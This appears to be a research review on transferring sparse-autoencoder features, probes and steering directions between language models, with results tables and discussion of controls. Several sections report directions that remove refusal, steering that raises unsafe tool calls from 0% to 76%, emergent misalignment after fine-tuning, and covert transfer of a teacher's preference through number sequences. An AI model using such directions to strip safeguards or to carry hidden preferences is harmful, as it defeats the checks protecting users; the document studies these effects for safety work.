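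Some features with unusual roles in GPT-2 small kept them after transfer to GPT-2 medium. Two features have large activations in both models but point mostly along directions that the output head nearly ignores. Another feature reduces a particular kind of attention in a later layer. It still did this in GPT-2 medium but also increased the same kind of attention elsewhere, so its original description was only partly right for the new model.

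Transferred features can also remain informative even when their activation strengths are inaccurate. For eight classification tasks in Pythia, Chen and colleagues trained probes on a handful of SAE features in the small model and reused them in the larger one. Most worked much better than probes on random features, but those for identifying programming and human languages performed poorly. Retraining the probes on the same transferred features brought them close to native performance.

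### Steering towards a language

The clearest failures came from steering Gemma-2 to answer in another language. Chen and colleagues built a direction for each of 20 languages from 100 pairs of sentences from the European Parliament. They subtracted the mean activation on English tokens from the mean on tokens in the other language. They then used the map to transfer the direction to the target model and scaled it to length 1. While the model answered, they held the activation's component along the direction at its average for text in that language. They measured this average again in the target model, so the method requires running some text in that language through the target.

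The table gives the percentage of answers to 163 English prompts that came out in the intended language.

| Language | 2B, native | 2B, from 9B | 9B, native | 9B, from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bulgarian | 31 | 1 | 24 | 0 |

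Averaged over all 20 languages, native directions in the 2B model produced the right language 54% of the time, while directions transferred from the 9B model did so 29% of the time. Most transfers kept nearly all of the effect or lost nearly all of it, so the average poorly predicts the result for any single language.

Languages that are more common in web text transferred better. The maps were fitted on the same collection of text, so the most obvious explanation is that it contains too little text in the rarer languages. But the two models may also represent rare languages less similarly. Adding Bulgarian text to the map's training data and repeating the transfer would help separate these explanations.

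The 9B model's native results are 17% for Finnish and 9% or less for French, Hungarian, Italian, Lithuanian, Latvian, Dutch, Polish, Portuguese and Romanian. This looks more like a fault in the run than a fact about the languages, because the ten are consecutive when sorted by language code and the native direction works again for Slovak, Slovenian and Swedish, which come next. The transferred direction's apparent advantage in French therefore means little. Its collapse in Greek, where the native direction works well, is real evidence that the transfer failed.

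Directions for following formatting instructions also transferred weakly. Chen and colleagues suspect that the chat template is the cause. Its special tokens come just before the position where they measured these directions, and the text used to fit the maps never included those tokens. Some of the directions were also noisy before the transfer because they came from only about ten pairs of examples.

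### Aligning a model with a labelled atlas

Someone who wants only the labelled concepts may not need to build an SAE for the target model. Puri and colleagues connect target models to a labelled dictionary they call a concept atlas, which is a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma-2-2B with automatically written labels. They run 500,000 sentences through Gemma and the target model, then fit a matrix T directly between the SAE's feature strengths and the target model's activations.

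To steer towards a topic, a user searches the labels for relevant features and makes a vector q with a 1 for each of these and a 0 for the rest. For "dogs and cats", q combines four features, and for "driving and cars", more than thirty. After q and every row of T are scaled to length 1, the direction for the new model is T·q. The user adds this direction to the activation and rescales the result to the activation's original length.

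Scaling the rows to length 1 gives the Procrustes map an advantage in their comparison, because its rows already have that length and don't change. For a regression, the scaling erases the difference between coordinates that respond strongly to the atlas and coordinates that barely respond, which can change the direction. This may explain part of the regression's poor steering.

Puri and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards ten topics and had another language model judge whether the text expressed them. Their faithfulness score is the share of the possible improvement over no steering that was achieved at the best of ten steering strengths. To compare the atlas with native steering, they generated 136 to 171 sentences per topic and used the same sentences to build two directions, one from Llama's own activations and one from the atlas's features. The last column comes from a separate test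 in which they chose the features by topic instead.

| Layer | Native direction | Atlas, from sentences | Atlas, from chosen features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 20 | 27 |
| 12 | 49 | 38 | 37 |
| 19 | 51 | 37 | 43 |
| 25 | 34 | 28 | 47 |
| 30 | 38 | 38 | 55 |

The transferred directions built from sentences averaged 32.2, about 85% of the native directions' 37.8. Random directions averaged 2.5, so choosing the best strength can't explain the effect.

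The directions from chosen features averaged 41.6, more than the native ones. The two tests may have differed in other ways (random directions averaged 4.0 in the second), but the higher average suggests that the native directions could have been better. If so, the 5.6 points understate the loss from transfer. The score also doesn't measure whether the text is still readable, since a judge who looks only for the topic would accept text that repeats "garden" over and over. And topics such as gardening and video games are much easier targets than refusal or deception.

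The method's main attraction is that fitting takes only about 15 million tokens of text, compared with the 4 billion that one small SAE needed in Chen and colleagues' work. But the method doesn't give the new model a sparse encoder, so it can't list the few features active at a given token. It can still rank sentences by how well they match a feature. For 100 random features, these rankings had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86 in most of the layers tested.

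### Do separately trained SAEs find the same features?

If SAEs trained separately on two models learned the same features, one could match those features and copy the labels, so transfer would be less useful. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan et al., 2024) pairs features by how strongly their activations correlate on the same text. According to *SharedSAE*, this kind of matching needs a shared tokenizer and finds partners for only a minority of features.

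Low overlap doesn't prove that the models represent different things, because an SAE can divide the same information in more than one way, for instance by splitting the word "United" into two features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data and found that they learned different features, and *SharedSAE* cites this as evidence that even SAEs with different random seeds differ in most of their features. Transferring one dictionary avoids this source of mismatch because both models then use the same division.

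### One dictionary for several models

Another way to get a common set of features is to train a single dictionary on several models at once. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues (2024) introduced, learns one list of features from the activations of all the models together. Researchers mostly use it to find differences between a model and its fine-tuned version. In a universal SAE, the encoder of a randomly chosen model encodes each batch of training data, and every model's decoder reconstructs that model's activations from the resulting code. Both methods give each shared feature a separate direction in each model.

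*SharedSAE* applies the idea to four base models of about 1 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. For each stretch of text, it scales the models' feature scores to equal length, adds them, and activates the 128 features with the highest totals in all four models. Without the scaling, a model with large activations would dominate the totals. Half of the time, it selects features using the scores of a single random model instead, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is running.

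The comparison below uses one model at a time. Prediction recovered is the share of the model's predictive ability that the rebuilt activations keep. Replacing every activation with its average counts as zero. SPARC is an earlier joint method.

| Dictionary | Variance explained, average | Variance explained, Gemma-3 | Prediction recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate SAE for each model | 83% | 87% | 96.3% |
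| SharedSAE | 80% | 82% | 95.7% |
| Universal SAE | 76% | 79% | 92.5% |
| SPARC | 61% | 25% | 77.0% |
| Crosscoder | 57% | 23% | 88.2% |

Sharing a dictionary therefore costs little in these models, although SPARC and the crosscoder are at a disadvantage because they normally choose features with all the models present. The same feature's activations also correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as those of features matched after separate training. Training rewards this agreement directly, so it is weaker evidence of shared concepts than it appears. (Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, add a private dictionary for each model, but they tested only image models.)

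One can add a new model later by freezing the dictionary and training only that model's encoder and decoder. *SharedSAE* left out each of the four models in turn and added it this way. On average, the added model reached 98% of the explained variance of its own separate SAE. For Gemma-3, a linear alignment in the style of the concept atlas reached only 69%. Training a new encoder takes more work than fitting a linear map, but the gain in explained variance justifies it when the SAE has to describe individual activations.

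Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, map several models' activations into a common space and train one ordinary SAE there. For the same text, any two models shared about 24 of their 32 active features. This held even for an OLMo model added after the SAE was trained. But Kim et al. had kept only models for which a linear map to a Llama model could pick out the matching text among 4,096 more than half of the time. The map succeeded at least 90% of the time for the models they kept and at most 5% for those they rejected, so they tested the SAE only on models that are easy to align.

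### Whether the labels stay correct

A transferred SAE can reconstruct the new model's activations well even when some of its feature labels are no longer correct. For example, a feature labelled "chess" might respond to all board games in the new model. Scoring the old label against the feature's activations in the new model directly tests whether the label still fits.

*SharedSAE* evaluates feature labels with automatic scores from 0 to 1. Clarity measures how well the feature separates text that fits the label from other text, and faithfulness measures whether steering with the feature produces the labelled concept. For each feature, the researchers took the label with the highest clarity in any one model and kept it if that clarity was at least 0.9. The kept labels had an average clarity of 0.89 across the models, so most of their descriptive value transferred.

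However, only 30% of features had such a label. The low share is mostly due to weak automatic labelling, since even the separate SAEs had clear labels for only 4% to 10% of their features. Anyone using a transferred dictionary should therefore check the quality of the source labels before blaming the transfer for a bad label.

Labels were less reliable for predicting the effects of steering. The transferred labels had an average faithfulness of 0.21. The correlation between a feature's faithfulness in one model and in another was 0.46, compared with about 0.9 for clarity. A label can correctly describe when a feature is active in the new model but misdescribe what the feature does there, much as with the attention feature in GPT-2.

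The evidence is weaker for models added later. *SharedSAE* found that the frozen dictionary reconstructs an instruction-tuned Llama model's activations as well as a separate SAE does, and concludes that the labels carry over, but reconstruction quality doesn't test the labels. A more direct check compared the activations of six features in three added models with those in the original models. The correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.99, but six hand-picked features can't represent a whole dictionary.

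An alternative is to transfer the tool that writes the labels and use it to describe the target's own features. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to explain a feature from its decoder direction. With a small adapter, a version built on a 27-billion-parameter model described features from one layer of a 1-billion-parameter model better than a version built on the smaller model itself. This method still requires an SAE for the target, but it doesn't assume that existing labels fit the target's features.

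Labels can fail within a single model too. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests them on Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Features with labels about meaning missed that meaning up to four times as often in Serbian as in English, and more often in Cyrillic than in Latin script, although the words were the same. Nothing in the labels indicated the problem. Labels tested only on English text, as those in SharedSAE were, therefore need to be tested again before they are used in another language, even if the transfer was perfect.

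## What differences in size, family, architecture and training do to transfer

When a transferred tool fails in a very different model, the cause is often something other than the difference between the models. The text used to fit the map may not cover what the tool steers or monitors, or the steering may be far too weak for the target's activations. A better map would fix the first problem, and stronger steering would fix the second. If the target doesn't respond even to a tool built for it, the limit is in the target itself. Many studies changed the models and the method at the same time, so it takes some work to separate their effects.

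### From small models to larger ones

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues study models that can call tools, such as a function that filters job applicants. A model may refuse a harmful request in words and make the forbidden call anyway, so *PRISM* counts the unsafe calls a model proposes and ignores the surrounding text. The requests involve discrimination, invasion of privacy, deception and manipulation.

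They build the direction from each model's own behaviour. The model answers every request four times, and z is the share of its answers that contain an unsafe call. The direction is a weighted sum of the activations at the last token of the request, scaled to length 1:

d ∝ Σ (z − mean z)·h.

If the mean is 0.25, a request that led to unsafe calls in two of four answers gets a weight of 0.25, and one that never did gets −0.25. They add up the sums for five languages. (A direction from a single language also worked in the other four. It kept all of its effect in Qwen3.5-9B and about half in Llama-3.1-8B.)

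To move the direction to a larger model, they ran 1,024 benign tool-use requests through both models, reduced each model's activations to 256 principal components and fitted a ridge regression between the two sets. They chose the strength separately for each target, excluding any that lowered accuracy on ordinary tool use by more than five points.

The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of responses with an unsafe call. Adding the direction should raise this share, and subtracting the direction should lower it. In the first test, the prompt also included an instruction to refuse harmful requests.

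| Target | Direction | Unsafe without steering | Transferred | Native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | added | 0% | +76.01 | +0.88 |
| Ministral-3-14B | added | 0.75% | +3.62 | +7.38 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | added | 4.38% | +27.50 | +76.82 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | subtracted | 1.00% | no strength selected | no strength selected |
| Ministral-3-14B | subtracted | 18.57% | −7.65 | −2.76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | subtracted | 48.36% | −35.15 | −29.92 |

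The Qwen result is missing because the model never made a call that could have counted as unsafe in 340 trial responses without steering. Steering therefore could not reduce the number of unsafe calls at any strength. This was not a failure of the map, since a direction transferred through the same map raised unsafe calls from 0% to 76%.

Neither native nor transferred directions are better in every case, and some of the differences in the table come from the strengths at which the directions were applied. For subtraction in Ministral, the native strength set by the procedure was only a quarter of the transferred one. At equal strength, the native direction cut unsafe calls by 10.54 points, so the transferred direction recovered 73% of its effect. Two other rows already compare equal strengths, and there the transferred direction recovered 49% of the native effect when added in Ministral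 and 117% when subtracted in Llama.

Qwen's native direction barely works, probably because Qwen3.5-27B misbehaves too rarely to provide enough examples. In the final test without the instruction to refuse, Qwen3.5-27B made unsafe calls in 8 of 800 responses, compared with 19 of 800 for the smaller model. The native direction was also applied at half the strength of the transferred one, and without a comparison at equal strength it is hard to say how much each factor matters. A smaller model that misbehaves more often may therefore be better than the target for building the tool.

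After the reduction to 256 components, Qwen's direction kept 24% of its squared length, Ministral's 59% and Llama's 42%. Qwen's direction lost the most yet had the largest effect, so a low percentage is a reason to test a transferred direction carefully but not to discard it.

Random directions of the same length as the transferred ones changed the rate of unsafe calls by at most 1.63 points in the three target models. However, a direction built from shuffled labels worked better than the transferred one when added to Llama. The transferred directions lowered accuracy on ordinary tool use by at most 2.19 points.

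It is less clear what the direction represents. In the smaller models, it is almost identical (cosines above 0.99) to a direction built from whether the model calls any tool in response to these requests. It may therefore control the model's willingness to act on a harmful request rather than its recognition of harm.

The size of the effect also depends on which language model judges the calls. Three models assigned the labels, and no human checked them. For Llama-3.1-70B, two of the judges disagreed on 59% of the calls they reviewed, and the reduction ranged from 12.38 points under one judge to 38.62 under another. The relative reduction varied much less, with subtracting the direction removing 68% to 73% of the unsafe responses under each judge. The 800 responses per condition come from only 40 scenarios. Bonás and colleagues tested the effect on executed actions only in the smaller models.

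### Labels from a compressed copy

A compressed copy of a model can help when the original misbehaves too rarely to provide enough examples for building a direction. Bonás and colleagues stored each of the smaller models at 4 bits per weight instead of 16 and had the copy answer the same requests. They then built a second direction from the original's activations, using the copy's answers as labels. This method needs no map between models because the direction is built and used in the original's activation space.

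Compression increased the number of unsafe responses from 28 to 56 of about 700 in Qwen3.5-9B and from 98 to 188 in Ministral-3-8B, but reduced it from 459 to 371 in Llama-3.1-8B. The directions built from the two sets of labels had cosine similarities of 0.98, and their average effects differed by at most 1.8 points.

The copy's labels are most useful when there are few scenarios. When the researchers drew random subsets of eight groups of related scenarios, they could not compute a direction for Qwen in 12.2% of the subsets with the original's labels, compared with 1.1% with the copy's. They didn't test whether the directions from these small subsets steer well. They also didn't move a direction built from the copy's labels to a larger model, which would be an obvious way to combine the two methods.

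### Whether small models are worse targets

According to Armstrong and colleagues, *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models* (Agarwal, 2026) found that steering transfers for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters and degrades below that. Armstrong and colleagues' results for their own two smallest targets contradict a general limit of this kind. When the fitting text included task prompts, the refusal direction recovered 97% of the native effect in Llama-3.2-1B and 102% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The difference in size between source and target hardly mattered either. A direction from Llama-3.2-1B recovered 101% of the native effect in Llama-3.1-70B, and one moved the other way recovered 96%.

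The two findings may be compatible, because they use different measures. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) describes Agarwal's measure as a win rate at a chosen strength. A win rate depends on how well the target model responds to steering in general, while recovery compares the transferred direction with the native one. Llama-3.2-1B refuses only 53% of harmless prompts when steered with its own refusal direction, so even a perfect transfer would look mediocre by refusal rate alone.

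The choice of steering strength could matter just as much. Pinto steered models in ordinary chat and in an agent setting, where the model works through a task with tools, then divided the effect in the agent setting by the effect in chat. In Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 depending on the strength, even though the direction stayed the same. Researchers who compare effects at a single strength can therefore easily mistake a shift in the required strength for a loss of effect. If small models need a different strength from large ones, the same mistake could produce an apparent size limit.

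Small size does limit some tools, though. On the ARC science questions, the native correctness direction lowered Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 37% to 34% and raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's only from 45% to 49%. Armstrong and colleagues excluded both models as targets for that reason. A failed transfer to such a target can't show whether the map works, because there is little or no native effect to recover. Both models gained more than 35 points from their native directions on TruthfulQA, so the limit depends on both the model and the task.

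The best evidence against a general size limit therefore comes from experiments on refusal that used a map fitted on suitable text. To find out what caused the degradation below 1.7 billion parameters, one would have to test the native directions in the same small models at a range of strengths.

### Why Gemma deviates in some studies

Gemma models look unusual in several experiments and ordinary in others, partly because of the scale of their activations. Pinto found that steering in chat reaches half its full effect at a strength of 4.8 in Llama-3.1-8B, 33 in Qwen2.5-7B and 2,320 in Gemma-3-12B. Someone who tried strengths up to 100 in all three models would probably conclude that Gemma can't be steered.

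These strengths fit the variances that Sadeghi and Becker measured in the same Llama and Gemma models. Llama has 4,096 coordinates, each with a variance of 0.01, so a typical activation is about 6.4 from its class mean. Gemma has 3,840 coordinates with an average variance of 4,000 to 7,000, so the distance is 3,900 to 5,200. The half-effect strength is therefore about 0.75 times the typical distance in Llama and 0.45 to 0.6 times in Gemma. The two studies may have used different layers, but the calculation suggests that Gemma's strengths are huge only because its activations are on a larger scale. Relative to activation length, Armstrong and colleagues needed strengths of 0.1 to 0.4 for three Gemma-2 models, which were no larger than the 0.2 to 0.8 they needed for the other families.

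Differences in activation scale can't explain why a probe fails, because multiplying all activations by the same number leaves the probe's AUROC unchanged. The type of map between the models matters more. Kim and Han's probes did poorly in Gemma-2-9B when transferred through anchor coordinates, which are cosine similarities and can't correct for an activation dimension that varies far more than the rest.

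Suppose an activation has 3,000 coordinates with a standard deviation of 1 and one with a standard deviation of 200. Two typical activations then have a cosine of about 40,000/43,000, or 0.93, if the large coordinate has the same sign in both, and about −0.93 if it doesn't. The other 3,000 coordinates hardly affect the result. A ridge map, like the ones Sadeghi and Becker used to move probes into Gemma-3-12B, can give the large coordinate a small weight and use the rest. It is uncertain whether Gemma-2's activations are this lopsided at the layer Kim and Han used, but rescaling each coordinate before computing the cosines would test this.

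Converting a probe with the rule meant for steering directions also does far more damage in Gemma than in Sadeghi and Becker's other two models, because Gemma's difference of means is a poor probe. Using the right rule removes the problem.

Gaps in what the fitting text covers probably explain other failures. A difference between families can't explain why Chen and colleagues failed to transfer some rare languages, because both models belong to Gemma-2. After Armstrong and colleagues added task prompts to the fitting text, every refusal target recovered at least 97%, including all three Gemma-2 models.

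*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) reports the least favourable result for Gemma. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. Syed looked for a direction that reduces it in each of four models and tested each on 115 prompts. Gemma's own direction removed 21 misaligned answers, compared with 38 to 51 for those of Qwen, Llama and Ministral. It also failed the comparison with four random directions, because one of them was too effective. When Syed mapped the Gemma direction to the other three models, it removed 20 to 43 misaligned answers but failed the same comparison each time.

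A weak source direction is a plausible explanation for the failures with Gemma, since mapping a direction to another model cannot improve it. But a direction mapped from Qwen to Llama failed the same comparison, although both models had good native directions. The failures are therefore not specific to Gemma, and the results can be explained without assuming that Gemma represents concepts in a fundamentally different way.

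### The same pair of models under different maps

The choice of transfer method can change the results for one pair of models more than the choice of pair changes them under one good method. Sudakov and colleagues compared several ways of transferring a direction that removes refusal, each at the strength that worked best for the target's native direction. For one pair with Qwen2.5-7B as the target, the share of harmful requests that the model answered ranged from 0.8% to 77.3% across methods. Their own method, MATCHA, reached 19.0% for this pair and 47.1% for another, where it was the best method.

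The 77.3% came from *Command-V*, a method for a harder task than transferring a single direction. It reproduces the effect of a donor model's adapter (a small trained module that edits the model's activations) in a model with a different architecture. It needs only a small set of prompts, not the adapter's training data.

A low score under one map is therefore weak evidence that two families are incompatible. The evidence would be stronger if several maps failed on text that covers what the tool detects or steers, while the target model's native direction worked.

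### Encoders, diffusion models and mixtures of experts

Most studies that call their transfers "cross-architecture" move tools between families of decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right and predict the next token. These models differ in width, depth and tokenizer but work in much the same way. Only a few experiments involve other architectures.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cardenas Piepereit, 2026) tests whether models could exchange activations instead of text. It uses three decoder-only models (Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B) and FLAN-T5-base, in which an encoder reads the whole input before a decoder writes the output. A trained network converts one model's activation to another's coordinates. The conversion succeeds if the result is closer to the second model's activation for the same text than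 to its activations for other texts. In the three decoder-only pairs, it succeeded 45% to 50% of the time, well above chance. Cardenas Piepereit concludes that transfer, as currently implemented, depends on the architecture and isn't universal.

This is weak evidence about encoders, because FLAN-T5-base is the only model of its kind in the experiment, the smallest of the four, and trained on different data. The test is also much harder than transferring a steering direction, because it requires an entire activation to be right.

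In the later paper *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues built a safety direction in Llama-3.1-8B and mapped it into T5-XXL, an encoder of the same T5 line. They fitted the map on benign text only. T5-XXL is the text encoder of the image generator Flux1-Schnell, and steering it with the mapped direction reduced the success rate of attempts to get unsafe images from 30.7% to 3.3%. Steering that garbles the prompt could also reduce unsafe images, so the strength of this result depends on the controls and the quality of the remaining images. Still, the result suggests that transfer to encoders is probably possible in principle.

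Masked diffusion language models differ more from ordinary chatbots. They start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, and every position can draw on every other. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that refusal in such models depends on roughly a single direction, as it does in many ordinary models. The best direction from LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, did not work reliably when the researchers applied it directly to Llama-3-8B, although directions transferred well between English and Chinese within the diffusion model.

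Both models have activations of width 4,096, so the direction can be added without a map, but one would expect this to fail between two ordinary transformers as well. The failure is therefore not evidence against transfer between the two kinds of model.

Fitting a map to a diffusion model would also require choosing which filling-in steps to collect activations from, because the activations change from one step to the next. Steering had the most effect in the early steps and in the middle to late layers, so those are the natural places to collect the pairs. The last token is also less important than in a left-to-right model. Even tokens before the instruction gave effective refusal directions, since they can draw on the text that follows them.

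Mixture-of-experts models stay much closer to the standard design. Each layer has many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The experts all read from and write to the same residual stream, so a tool can work on it as usual, although steering might change which experts later layers use. Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest model in which the *VERS* direction for shorter reasoning worked, is a mixture-of-experts model.

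The size of the effect in the target models can't be compared with its size in the small model, because for each target the researchers chose the acceptable strength whose reduction in length came closest to the 48.8% they had measured in the small model. Similar reductions are therefore partly a result of that selection. The experiment does show that each target has a strength that produces the desired effect.

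State-space models, which carry information forward in a compact running state instead of attending to earlier tokens, remain largely untested as transfer targets. The closest evidence comes from Qwen3.5, which replaces attention in three quarters of its layers with a recurrent component related to those in state-space models. Sadeghi and Becker's probes transferred between Qwen3.5-9B and the two standard transformers about as well as they did between those two. Recurrent layers therefore don't seem to prevent transfer, at least when they share a residual stream with ordinary attention.

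### Base models and fine-tuned variants

Companies make chat models by training a base model to predict text, then training it further to follow instructions. Armstrong and colleagues transferred their correctness and sentiment tools between four base models and the instruction-tuned ones, in both directions. When the fitting text included task prompts, recovery was 93% to 101% for TruthfulQA and sentiment and 61% to 92% for ARC. They used only one random seed. They also did not steer the base models, so the result covers only tools that read activations.

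A base model and its fine-tuned version often don't need a map between them, because the fine-tuned version starts from the base model's coordinates. Belonging to the same model family is not enough. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) shows this with Qwen2.5 models. A 7-billion-parameter teacher with a preference for cats generated sequences of numbers, and the researchers fine-tuned other models on them. In a student from the same pretraining run as the teacher, the share of answers showing the cat preference rose from 2.0% to 67.7%. In students with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 14 billion parameters, it changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

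The researchers attribute the effect to the student learning the teacher's steering vector from its outputs. If that is right, training on the numbers transfers the preference only to a model with the same coordinates, and Qwen2.5 models of other sizes don't have them. Moving a tool from one size to another therefore requires a map even within a family.

A steering direction copied from one model to another may not work even when both come from the same base model. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar used 470 test items to study directions for cognitive biases, such as neglecting base rates. A direction that controlled an instruction-tuned model did not transfer cleanly to a related model trained to reason at length. One of their pairs was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which were trained separately from the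 same base model.

The coordinates may have diverged, but there are other possible explanations. The direction came from a probe's weights, which are often a poor choice for steering, and the researchers fixed its strength in advance. A model that reasons at length may also correct a bias before it answers, which would weaken the effect of even a perfectly transferred direction. By contrast, *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* describes a vector that works in a reasoning model without conversion.

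To check whether a variant needs a map, one can run the same text through both models and compute R², using the source's unchanged activations as the prediction for the target's. A value close to 1 means the coordinates have barely changed, so copying the tool directly is worth trying first. If the value is low but a fitted linear map raises it substantially, the information is still there in different coordinates. The tool still needs testing even if the score is good.

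### Behaviours the target lacks

A steering direction can change a target's behavior only if the target's later layers respond to it. Mistral-7B, for example, refused only 9% of harmful prompts without intervention, and its native refusal direction made it refuse at most 20% of harmless ones at any strength and depth that Armstrong and colleagues tried, so they left it out as a refusal target. Refusal directions taken from Mistral-7B still worked in other models, so it seems to represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests without acting on it much.

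Whether a behaviour counts as missing also depends on the measure. Kim and Han changed refusal in Mistral-7B by tens of percentage points, but their measure also counts harmless answers as refusals.

A target model that never shows a behaviour may still be capable of it. With an instruction to refuse harmful requests, Qwen3.5-27B proposed no unsafe tool calls in 800 responses, but it proposed them in 76% of responses when steered with the direction from a smaller model in the same family. It was clearly able to make the calls, but something normally prevented it. In a model that had never learned to call tools, the same direction could at most change the wording of the answer.

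The T5 encoder in Poppi and colleagues' experiment falls between these cases. It doesn't generate text, so it can't refuse, but it does represent what a prompt describes. A direction built from safe and unsafe examples can shift that content, and the image generator then produces a different image. So a direction may still be useful in a target model that lacks the behaviour it controls in the source, provided the target represents the underlying concept.

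### Access to the target and the largest models tested

Preparing a tool for a target model requires access to that model, even when the map between activations is fitted without labels. One has to run the target on the fitting text and record its activations, and steering also requires changing them while the model runs. In practice, one needs the model's weights or the cooperation of the company that has them, because ordinary access through an interface returns only text. Bonás and colleagues also needed 17 more scenarios to try different steering strengths in each target.

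Because transfer requires access to the target model's activations, researchers can't use it to monitor a closed model from outside, and attackers can't use it to remove such a model's refusals. Armstrong and colleagues point out that anyone with that access could find a refusal direction in the target directly, so transfer gives an attacker little new. The company that runs a closed model has that access and could carry its own tools from one version to the next.

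The largest target in these experiments is Qwen3-235B-A22B, which was given a direction from a smaller model of the same family. Between families, the largest are Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, both of which Armstrong and colleagues ran at 4-bit precision. The Qwen3.5 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, are among the newest. All of these models have public weights. Going from 1 to 72 billion parameters made little difference to refusal, which is some reason to expect the same in larger models. It doesn't show what happens in closed models whose size and architecture are not public.

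## Testing a transferred tool against controls and against a native one

A transferred direction can change the target's behaviour without carrying anything over from the source. The added vector may be large enough to disturb the model whatever its direction, or the map may turn every source direction into nearly the same vector. Control directions test for both explanations. Other tests compare the transferred tool with a native one and look for damage elsewhere in the model. Most of these tests are for steering, because a probe leaves the model unchanged and can fail only by giving wrong scores.

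### Random directions

The first control is a random vector with the same length as the transferred one, added at the same layer and token positions. If it changes the behaviour as much as the transferred vector does, the effect comes from the vector's length rather than its direction.

This control matters most when the aim is to remove a behaviour, because a disturbed model easily stops calling tools but rarely starts calling them with valid arguments. In *PRISM*, when the prompt told Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests, adding any of three random directions lowered the rate of unsafe tool calls by 10 to 15 percentage points. Subtracting the native direction at the same strength lowered it by 37 points, so disturbance alone might account for between a quarter and two fifths of that reduction.

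Random directions can also show whether an improvement is specific to the steering direction. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" and looked at questions that a model had answered wrongly but got right in at least one of five further attempts. Steering corrected between 3% and 11% of these answers, and random directions corrected 6% to 9%, so the corrections are not good evidence that steering towards "unknown" helped the model recall the fact.

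One random direction is not enough as a control, because a transferred direction with no special effect would still beat all of n random directions with probability 1/(n + 1), which is 25% for three and 5% for nineteen. Bonás and colleagues used three, and Pinto requires at least five. Three are enough to make a gap of 76 points against zero convincing, as in Qwen3.5-27B, but not a gap of a few points.

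To rule out accidental overlap with the native direction, some studies add a control direction orthogonal to it, usually by drawing a random vector and subtracting its component along the native direction. At width 1,536, as in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the subtraction typically removes less than 0.1% of the vector's squared length, so the control amounts to one more random vector. Subtracting the native component from the transferred direction would be more informative. If the remainder still works, the transferred tool acts at least partly through something the native direction doesn't contain.

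Neither control can reveal a fault in the map. Suppose a map stretches one of 1,000 directions by a factor of 100 and leaves the others unchanged. After mapping, a random source direction typically has more than four fifths of its squared length along the stretched direction, and so does nearly any other source direction. The control for this fault is a random source direction passed through the map. Armstrong and colleagues add such a direction to a copy of the activations from one class of prompts, map both versions and take the difference of their means, so the control is rescaled in the same way as the tool. It recovered 0% of the refusal effect and left the sentiment probe at 47.5% accuracy.

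The control went through only the general map, although the best reported results come from maps that include task prompts. Those prompts vary widely in harmfulness, so a map that includes them could turn more source directions towards refusal. The difference is probably small, since only 512 of the 5,912 texts are task prompts, but a control should go through the same map as the tool.

### A case where random directions did as well

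The clearest failure on these controls is in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*. Syed fine-tuned four small models on insecure code, and they then often put code into answers that didn't call for it. The misalignment score is the number of such answers to 115 prompts. The direction is the fine-tuned model's mean activation on those prompts minus the original model's. A ridge map fitted on the same prompts converts the direction for another model.

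Six of the 12 transfers lowered the count by at least 13, and the other six lowered it by at most one. The table shows whether each control removed at least half as many of these answers as the transferred direction did.

| Transfer | Answers with code, before → after | Random | Orthogonal | Wrong layer or source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma → Qwen | 70 → 27 | yes | no | yes |
| Qwen → Llama | 79 → 33 | yes | yes | yes |
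| Gemma → Llama | 79 → 56 | yes | yes | yes |
| Qwen → Ministral | 55 → 30 | yes | yes | no |
| Gemma → Ministral | 55 → 35 | yes | yes | yes |
| Ministral → Llama | 82 → 69 | yes | yes | yes |

Syed concludes that linear maps can't correct misalignment in another model in a targeted way, but the length of the vectors may explain the result. In Qwen, random directions as long as the native one changed at most 2 answers, while a random direction as long as the one mapped from Gemma removed at least 22 at the same layer. The method doesn't rescale the mapped vectors, so they could easily be much longer than native ones. A vector that long may work whatever its direction, in which case the comparison can't show whether the mapped direction was a good one. Repeating the test with every vector scaled to the native length would settle this.

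Syed also steers only at the last layer and the last token of the prompt. No later layer processes that activation, so steering can affect the answer only by changing its first token. Many directions can change one token, and a different first token may be enough to keep code out of the rest of the answer.

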